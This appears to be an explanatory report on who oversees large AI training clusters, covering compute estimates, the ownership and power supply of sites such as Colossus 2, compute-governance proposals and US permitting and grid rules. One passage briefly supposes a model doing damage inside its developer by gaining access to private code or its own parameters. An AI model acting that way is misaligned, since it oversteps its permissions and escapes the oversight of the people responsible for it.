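# Who Oversees the Large Computing Clusters Built for Advanced AI

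## What is an AI training cluster, and what does it mean to govern one?

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised processors, joined by a fast network, that a company can use as one machine to train an AI model. No single public body oversees all of a cluster. Local and state authorities decide on the building and its power supply, export-control officials decide which countries the chips may go to, and a few recent laws require developers to disclose something about their models. The computing itself gets the least oversight, that is, who runs what on the chips, for how long and for what purpose.

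The problem is fairly new, because governments used to own the largest AI supercomputers. In early 2019 the leading one was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that, across about 500 systems, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but they consider the shift to private ownership large enough that the finding holds despite the missing data.

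### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, made by the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expresses each facility's performance in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the peak performance of one H100.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building its Llama 3 models, describes one such cluster. Sixteen chips sit in a rack, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building form a cluster of about 24,000. Meta used up to 16,000 of these chips for its largest model. Each chip works on part of the job and passes its results to others over a network, which is as much a part of the cluster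 as the chips are. The whole group synchronises after every training step.

A data centre is the building or campus, with its power and cooling, that houses one or more clusters. Where a cluster ends is less clear. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to any amount of computing that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Pilz and colleagues count only systems on one contiguous campus. The distinction matters because a legal duty that attaches to a single building can fail to cover a company that links two of them.

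Training produces or improves a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but users ask for many answers, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that inference already used most AI computing. Both can run on the same chips, and a company can often switch a cluster from one to the other without any change visible to neighbours or in satellite images.

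Several of the companies that build these clusters say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they don't share a definition of it. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while others use the term more loosely for a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Neither definition gives an inspector much to measure before a model exists, and lawmakers have tended to measure the amount of computing instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that a rule tied to capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover what a model can do only after its training has ended, or even after its release.

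### Two conversions: from chips to computing, and from power to chips

That count is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures all the computing that went into a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A developer can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a common approximation of six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in that data. Meta's planning for Llama 3 pointed to a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. By this rule, the training would take about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the stated budget of 3.8 × 10^25.

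Outsiders seldom know either number and have to start from the hardware. They need the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that speed which the job really achieves (its utilisation) and the running time. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that the values are half as high without it. This leaves roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation:

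100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The target of 10^26 FLOP is not arbitrary: by Belfield's account it had become, in 2024, the standard trigger for additional legal scrutiny.

The 40% is a reasonable assumption. Pilz and colleagues use it as an average, and Meta measured 38 to 43% on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. But the Beam developers, using Nvidia's newer B300 chips, reached only 21% in steady running, and 18% when they included the slow warm-up after restarts. At 21%, the 29 days would become 55. The time could just as easily be shorter, because the H100's listed speed doubles when a developer trains with 8-bit numbers. Someone who knows only the number of chips can therefore estimate a month's computing to within a factor of about two at best.

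The second conversion is from power to chips. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus, the Memphis cluster of xAI (now SpaceXAI), at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW in March 2025. That is about 1.5 kW per chip, so a 50 MW site can power roughly 33,000 such chips. On the assumptions above, they would take about three months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

An H100 by itself draws at most 700 W. To estimate the whole site's power use per chip, Pilz and colleagues multiply this by 2.03 for the other parts of the servers and the network, and by 1.10 for cooling and power conversion losses, which gives 1.56 kW. Their figure for Colossus appears to come from the same formula, so its match with 1.5 kW is not an independent check. The comparison with systems whose owners had published a power figure is a better check, and there the estimates correlated with the published values at 0.97.

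Newer hardware needs less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, the successor in Memphis, at about 946 MW in November 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), relays an Epoch AI estimate of about 1.11 million H100-equivalents for the same site. Together these figures give 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. The 946 MW cover only the computing equipment, and an H100 measured the same way takes about 1.42 kW. Fifty megawatts of equipment could therefore power about 35,000 H100s, or newer chips with the computing power of about 59,000, so the figure of 33,000 is a low estimate for a modern site.

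Megawatt figures also depend on what a source measures. According to Epoch AI, the power of a whole facility is 20 to 50% higher than that of its computing equipment, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. If a site's electricity meter shows an average of 50 MW, its capacity is probably 63 to 83 MW.

Growth on this scale makes any fixed compute threshold easier to reach. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one job at an optimistic 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

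### Why computing looks governable

The main argument for compute governance, which means steering AI through its hardware, is that computing is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, argue that this is because computing is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

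Large AI clusters can be detected because of their size. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts, occupied buildings as large as several football fields, and required a long process of permits and power allocation. The largest site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI, a private institute, uses satellite images and permit records to track such sites in its *AI data centers* database. An owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. They worry more about training spread over many smaller sites, because there would be less to see at each one.

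Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, in the last resort by disconnecting them. A chip busy with one job also cannot do another. Algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because anyone who obtains a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability helps a regulator most when one company rents chips from another, because the owner can cut off the renter's access. No outside provider can do that to a developer that owns its cluster.

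People can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Sastry and colleagues go further, writing that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems right for a cluster's capacity but is harder to accept for the computing actually used. Utilisation alone can halve that figure, and an outsider without the operator's logs cannot tell whether the chips were used for one model, for twenty or not at all in a given month.

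The last property, concentration, is the one that lets governments act before a cluster exists. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who develops and runs advanced AI. A government could learn this through reports from cloud providers (companies that rent out computing) or an international register of chips. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets computing, for example by paying for universities' access or pooling resources in a joint international project. The third is enforcement, which means acting against those who break the rules. Here they discuss physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, and controls that would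 require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. Visibility is the least intrusive use because it requires only information, while allocation and enforcement require a government to be able to refuse someone a resource.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only finished AI products, as governments do in most industries, comes too late for the gravest risks. A trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so a thief could use a stolen copy almost anywhere unnoticed. A model can also do damage before release, inside the company that made it, if it gains access to private code or its own parameters.

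Other objections are harder to answer, and advocates of compute governance raise many of them. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and a narrow model, such as one trained on biological data, might be dangerous with very little. Reports on clusters would attract spies, monitoring of computing could expose private data, and a licence requirement could protect the largest companies from competition. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if more computing stopped yielding better models or if training no longer needed large concentrations of chips. So far, the evidence on the second point supports him. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though this trend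 doesn't show that a rule based on computing catches the right models.

### The site, the chips, the computing and the model

To govern a cluster can mean to hold authority over any of four different things, and each leaves its own kind of record.

The site is the land, the building, the power supply and the emissions. Many of its permits and grid-connection records are public, and they can reveal more than the owner does. QTS, a data-centre landlord, does not name the tenants of its 921 MW campus in Henrico County, Virginia. *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, reports that the company's staff read 774 permits from the surrounding roads and found Meta named for five buildings and Microsoft for four. The permits do not show what the machines inside are doing.

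Authority over the chips is the power to decide who may make, sell, buy and possess them. An official with this power can trace a shipment to its buyer but may know little about how the chips are used after that.

The computing is the work a cluster does, meaning which jobs run, for which customer and on how many chips. A company is usually best placed to observe it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a cloud provider could probably tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much computing a customer has used, based on billing records and technical data that it largely has already. The provider could not learn which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. When a developer runs its own data centre, the company in a position to observe the work is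 the developer itself.

Authority over the model covers its abilities, testing, security and release. Unlike the other three, a model can leave the cluster, and a regulator with full powers over the cluster loses control of the model once someone copies its trained parameters to another machine. A regulator of models may never have reason to ask where the training took place.

The four can also belong to different companies at a single site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus and Anthropic as its user, so an official would have to ask one company about the site's power supply and another about a model trained there.

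## Who builds, owns and runs the largest clusters?

A large cluster needs a landowner, a builder, lenders, a power supplier, a chip owner, an operator and at least one laboratory that trains or runs models on it. A list that names one company per site leaves out most of these roles. Even at Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, more than one company fills them.

### Colossus 2, role by role

xAI does hold the land. Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in a data centre directory, records that an affiliate called CTC Properties bought three parcels in the Whitehaven district for $80 million. The parcels cover about 100 acres and included a million-square-foot warehouse. xAI also led the construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres, says xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen months.

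The power comes from just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI acquired a former Duke Energy power plant there in mid-2025, and that Mississippi regulators gave it temporary approval to run gas turbines at the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have chosen the location to get approval faster. xAI plans to expand the supply through a partnership with Solaris, a turbine supplier.

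It is harder to tell who owns the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner, but in January 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure. This fund was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, to lease to an xAI subsidiary for its second data centre. According to State Street, an asset manager, a newly created company buys the chips directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years, with investors' equity covering the remaining $1.9 billion of the price. The lease is "triple-net", so the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent, and the fund owns the chips but has no part in running them.

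The $5.4 billion is about 15% of the whole site's capital cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $35.8 billion, so the fund's share is substantial but probably not a majority. Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills* (2025) described a larger original plan, a $20 billion vehicle under which xAI would at first own none of the chips planned for Colossus 2. Nvidia is an investor in the leasing arrangement, according to Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips*.

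SpaceX, which acquired xAI, trains its own models at Colossus 2 and shares the site with at least one direct competitor. In its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, SpaceX writes that it is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity there and at Colossus 1. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the passage on his blog (Willison (2026)). Epoch AI names a third user, the coding-software company Cursor. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to contract terms quoted by the newsletter writer robonomics in *SpaceX*. Robonomics places those chips at Colossus 2 and estimates that about 40% of the site's chips are now rented out, though that figure depends on a guess about how many Anthropic uses.

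### Who could switch the machines off

SpaceXAI, as the operator, can immediately stop any machine. Elon Musk, who controls the company, also claimed in a post quoted by Willison that SpaceX may reclaim computing power from its customer Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this clause was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

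SpaceX hardly needs such a clause, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the S-1. Gizmodo reported that Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The payments could run until May 2029, but neither company is bound to stay until then. Google's contract has the same notice period from the end of 2026. An official register of who uses which cluster could therefore be out of date within three months of publication.

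The lenders have less direct power. Apollo's loan is first-lien, so the lender has first claim on the assets if the borrower defaults, and SpaceX now guarantees the lease. As long as somebody pays the rent, neither the fund nor its lender has an obvious reason to interfere with the machines.

A judge with no authority over AI could probably have stopped one of the world's largest clusters on air-pollution grounds. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued over the Southaven turbines that supply its electricity, alleging that xAI was running them without permits. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction to shut them down. According to Cleanview, xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. xAI had reason to stress this dependence while fighting a shutdown, but Baxtel's entry also describes the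 site as powered mainly by its own turbines.

### Other ways to divide the roles

At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon holds most of the roles and Anthropic uses the cluster. Amazon's cloud business began construction there in September 2024, on a 1,200-acre site. Seven of the 30 planned buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Anthropic as the user and Amazon as the owner of the chips, which Epoch AI believes are Amazon's own Trainium2 model. Anthropic can stop its own jobs, but it can't prevent Amazon from cutting off its access.

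At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is the developer, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI uses the machines. According to TensorFeed, an online tracker, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a joint venture owned 80% by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta, and the utility Entergy Louisiana supplies its power.

Epoch AI's estimates for three of these sites, published between June and October 2026, show that the owner and the user often differ. Its figures for the first Colossus come from *Colossus 1*.

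| Site | Chip owner | Users | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 340 MW | 276,000 | $12.9 billion |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (part leased from a Valor fund) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |

Anthropic appears in every row and owns none of the chips.

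### How large the largest are, and how well anyone knows

Pilz and colleagues, whose finding on private ownership opened this report, give the best account of the long-term trend. They found systems through automated Google searches, existing lists of supercomputers and manual searches, and included those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. To measure growth, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025.

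Among these, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and better chips each contributed about half of the growth, a factor of 1.6 a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs nearly doubled. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year while those of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold, so the public sector fell behind.

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China had about 15%. China's share had reached about 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that peak was real or came from gaps in their data. Customers abroad can rent many of these machines over the internet, so a machine's location doesn't show who uses it.

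The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the 80% private share is probably too low.

Pilz and colleagues projected from these trends that a leading system in June 2026 would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents and require 600 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had passed both figures by August, with more than twice the projected computing capacity.

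In Epoch AI's ranking, updated on 6 November 2026, New Carlisle is first by power, Colossus 2 is second, and Stargate Abilene is third with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order will change as construction continues. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is planned to be the largest, with 2,263 MW in 2028, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925 MW and a Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750 MW.

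The current ranking is also fairly uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW, which could place it first or third. Epoch AI's database page lists it first, at 1,246 MW, and is probably the more recent of the two sources.

The choice of unit matters as much as the error. Colossus 2 has about 36% more computing capacity than New Carlisle on 9% less power, because its Nvidia chips do more computing per watt than New Carlisle's Amazon chips. The two sites would therefore rank in opposite order depending on whether a rule set its threshold in megawatts or in operations per second.

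Both the ranking and the database concentrate on very large sites, roughly those that will need 100 MW or more when complete. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that at the end of March 2026 its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold. It looked for the largest sites first and thinks it is unlikely to have missed many bigger ones. The other three quarters of capacity is presumably spread over smaller data centres, which matters if smaller sites can work together.

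### A stated aim without a known size

Some projects attract attention for their stated goals rather than their size. In 2024 SingularityNET, a company led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, announced a worldwide network of supercomputers to host and train the components of artificial general intelligence. The first machine was due to start up that September and be complete by early 2025, according to Live Science's *New supercomputing network could lead to AGI, scientists hope*. The company planned to use Nvidia's L40S, H200 and GB200 chips, AMD processors and Tenstorrent server racks, so it depended largely on the same suppliers as its far larger competitors. Digital Trends' *A modular supercomputer built to birth AGI could be online* explains that the public would buy access with tokens, and that data from their sessions would be used in further experiments.

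Neither report gives a chip count, a power figure or a location. Both appeared before the first machine was due, so they are evidence only of a plan. Whether SingularityNET finished the machine, and at what size, is unconfirmed.

Live Science mentions that Fetch.ai, a partner of SingularityNET, had invested $100 million in its own computing platform. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the first Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including the surrounding hardware. At that price, $100 million would buy fewer than 3,000 chips, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million. If SingularityNET spent a similar amount, its machine would, by this rough estimate, be several hundred times smaller than Colossus 2.

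Lawmakers could base oversight on a declared aim of building AGI or on computing capacity. A duty based on the declared aim would cover SingularityNET at any size, but a company could escape it by no longer using the word "AGI". A duty based on capacity would probably not cover SingularityNET but would cover Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented mainly to relieve limits on its paying users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

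### When several sites work as one machine

A duty based on capacity also depends on what counts as one machine. Epoch AI's database treats buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. This rule is convenient for counting buildings, but engineers running a training job need to know whether the sites can exchange results fast enough to keep the chips busy.

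The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its share of a large batch of data to compute a gradient, the set of adjustments that would improve the model's parameters. The sites then combine their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and start on the next batch.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), by Sevilla and Troynikov, describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre would connect them. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the largest known run at the time, and would last about 100 days.

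The calculation turns on how often the sites must synchronise. With 2,000 trillion tokens of training data and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, there would be about 1.8 million updates:

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds for a signal to travel the network

Sevilla and Troynikov allowed 5% of each training step for communication, or about a quarter of a second. The signal's travel time takes up only a tenth of this. Most of the rest is spent sending the gradients, which are as large as the model, in this example 72 trillion parameters. Each link would need to carry 6 × 10^15 bits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, they estimated that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and that the delay would be five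 days at most.

The weakest assumption is the batch size, which was extrapolated from much smaller models. If batches that large turned out to waste data, the sites would have to synchronise more often. Faster links could make up for some of this, but the delay can't be shorter than the signal's travel time.

Companies already train models across several sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested multi-site training on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has described plans for a wide network of AI data centres that could share large training jobs. SemiAnalysis thinks Google could link its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska and use several gigawatts to train one model.

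Sevilla and Troynikov still expect companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. Every long link adds a possible point of failure, and each site needs its own permits. The multi-gigawatt campuses in Epoch AI's ranking fit that expectation. Linked sites are more likely to matter where a company can't get enough power in one place, or where a law makes a single large site unattractive.

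Their result depends on dedicated fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, which joins a developer's data centres, from "decentralised" training, which pools machines from many contributors. Decentralised training usually relies on the ordinary internet, where the obstacles are far greater. Epoch AI calculates that the simplest form of data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters at typical home upload speeds. Groups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have cut the traffic enough to train models with billions of parameters this way, but these are still far smaller than the largest commercial models.

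Nearby data centres can also be hard to combine. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1 contains three types of Nvidia chip, and in synchronised training the faster ones must wait for the slowest. Serving users is easier to divide, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Musk said SpaceX rented the site out because training had already moved to Colossus 2. On either account, SpaceX was not using the two sites as one machine, even though it owned both and both were in Memphis.

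## Which authorities decide whether a cluster can be built and powered?

In the United States, a city or county decides whether a data centre may go on a given site. State and local agencies decide on its water use and air pollution, and utilities and their regulators on its electricity. These bodies judge each site separately, so most have no reason to ask whether Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 work as one machine. No federal agency licenses data centres as such. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a legal commentary on a federal permitting bill, treats construction as depending first on community support, and then on state and local zoning, siting and permits.

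### Five approvals

A typical project needs five kinds of approval. Developers often seek several at once and the details vary by state, but the usual pattern is this:

| Approval | Authority | What the applicant discloses | What the authority may refuse | Public file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Site plan, building size, noise, traffic | A rezoning or special permit; rarely a use that the code already allows | Yes, with hearings, though the tenant may be unnamed |
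| Water | Local utility for supply, state agency for discharge | Expected volumes, content of the waste water | Supply beyond the system's capacity; discharge that breaches water standards | Discharge permits yes, supply contracts not always |
| Air | State or local air agency, under federal law | Number and type of turbines and generators, expected emissions | Equipment that would exceed legal limits | Yes, usually with a comment period for large sources |
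| Grid connection | Utility and regional grid operator | Peak demand, timetable, financial deposit | Connection before the necessary upgrades are complete | In part |
| Electricity tariff | State utility commission | Contracted capacity, length of contract, security for costs | Rates or terms that it considers unfair to other customers | Tariffs yes, individual contracts often with deletions |

Zoning gives opponents their best opportunity to challenge a data centre, and opposition has grown. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites polling in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Edwards' *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) reports that data centres also became an issue in ballot measures at the November 2026 midterm elections.

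A state can also stop every project above a certain size, regardless of its merits. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered state agencies to hold back permits for data centres of 50 MW or more until the state completes a general study of their environmental impact. According to POWER Magazine's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, 14 states were considering moratoriums or bans that month.

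Local officials sometimes know more than they can tell residents. Developers often ask them to sign confidentiality agreements before serious talks begin, and many state public-records laws exempt trade secrets. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from The Oregonian, a newspaper. It gave up the case in December 2022, and the figures showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Such secrecy weakens zoning in particular, because residents can't make much use of a council hearing if they don't know who the applicant is or how much water it wants.

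Federal environmental review applies only when a project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land. On federal land the government is also the landlord, and it has used that role to speed up projects. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on data-centre permitting directed the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make suitable land available. It favoured projects that add more than 100 MW of electricity demand or whose sponsors commit at least $500 million.

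Above the local utility, federal and state regulators share authority over the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale power sales, while the states regulate what customers pay their local utility. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to either defend their rules for very large customers or propose new ones. All six have since filed proposals. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), FERC stressed that siting and retail rates would remain with the states. The order did not include the operator of the main Texas grid, because most of that grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction. Oversight of the Stargate site in Abilene therefore falls mainly to Texas.

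PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has proposed the closest thing to an official list of large sites. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes a registry of every customer that takes 50 MW or more at one location, with a baseline for each customer's existing service. PJM would study any increase above that baseline, together with new power plants, in a single 12-month process. It has asked for some of the changes to take effect on 16 March 2027. PJM proposed the changes because demand is growing. It forecasts 32 GW of additional peak load between 2024 and 2030, and attributes 30 GW of it to data centres.

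Grid operators also have a safety interest in how these sites behave. If many large computing loads switch to backup power at once, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the network. PJM filed "ride-through" rules that would require computing sites to stay connected during brief disturbances, and referred to an incident in its region on 22 July 2026. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, sent FERC a separate proposal in November, as Patel reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). These rules would regulate the machines' electrical behaviour, so an engineer could check compliance without knowing what the machines compute.

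States can set terms for large electricity customers through tariffs. Pennsylvania's utility commission, for example, adopted a model tariff for customers of 50 MW or more, or 100 MW for several customers close together. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) reports that under the model, such a customer signs a contract for at least five years after a start-up period of three to five years. The customer owes minimum charges even if it shuts down, and pays for any network upgrade needed only because of it. The commission counts the site's gross demand, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by installing its own generators. The model is guidance, however, and each utility still has to propose its own tariff.

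### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI put several of these powers to the test by bringing its own power station on trailers. At Colossus 1 it ran as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP said had no permits. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. The Shelby County Health Department, the air regulator in Memphis, issued those permits in July 2025, when the cluster had already been running for about a year.

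The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality regulates the Southaven site that powers Colossus 2. In July 2025 the department wrote that it understood the site's turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. It therefore required no air permits, and xAI began installing the turbines that August. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. There were 59 by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and by October there were 69.

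The NAACP alleged that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Its later estimates, for a larger fleet, were more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. No court has tested either set of estimates, but the increase is roughly in line with the growth in the number of turbines.

Federal agencies disagreed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said in January 2026 that turbines of this kind do not count as mobile, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The NAACP sued on 14 April under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private parties enforce the law. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. It argued that permitting was Mississippi's job, that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary, and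 that the data centre was "a matter of paramount national security".

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but denied its request to dismiss it. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state governments "decline to enforce" the act. On October 30, she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan, that the NAACP had standing, and that private enforcement did not usurp the president's powers.

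The second ruling removes the company's main legal defence, and with it the state's basis for exempting the plant. It doesn't settle liability, and the turbines have kept running. When The Vanguard USA reported the ruling, more than six months after the lawsuit began, Brown had still not decided the NAACP's request for an injunction, and no authority had ordered the plant to shut down.

Mississippi's regulator still says the turbines comply with state rules. Those rules let temporary turbines run for up to 12 months, and the regulator has given some of them another five months because the permanent, permitted turbines are late. If the 12 months began when xAI installed the first turbines in August 2025, the extension would last until about January 2027. SpaceXAI promised in August 2026 to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, but Tom's Hardware reports that this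 could take at least a year.

The permits came late or not at all largely because construction was so fast. A contested air permit can take longer than the six months xAI took to build Colossus 2. If a regulator grants an exemption at the start, the cluster is already running, with customers and a claim to national importance, by the time anyone can challenge the exemption in court.

### The December 2026 act

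On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), the first federal statute to set rules specifically for data centres on who pays for the grid. It had passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes it as a bargain in which developers get faster approvals and new data centres must cover the cost of the power they need.

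Section 2107 of the act gives FERC 90 days, until 3 March 2027, to revise its 1994 policy on transmission pricing and propose a rule. The final rule is due within a year of the proposal. Under the new policy, utilities would charge data centres both an "embedded" and an "incremental" cost. The embedded cost is a share of the cost of existing lines and substations. The incremental cost is a reasonable assessment of the cost of what the utility must add to serve the new customer, such as a substation for that site alone. Utilities would have to credit the incremental payments against the total they collect from all customers, so they do not recover the same costs twice. Customers that accept interruptions would pay less.

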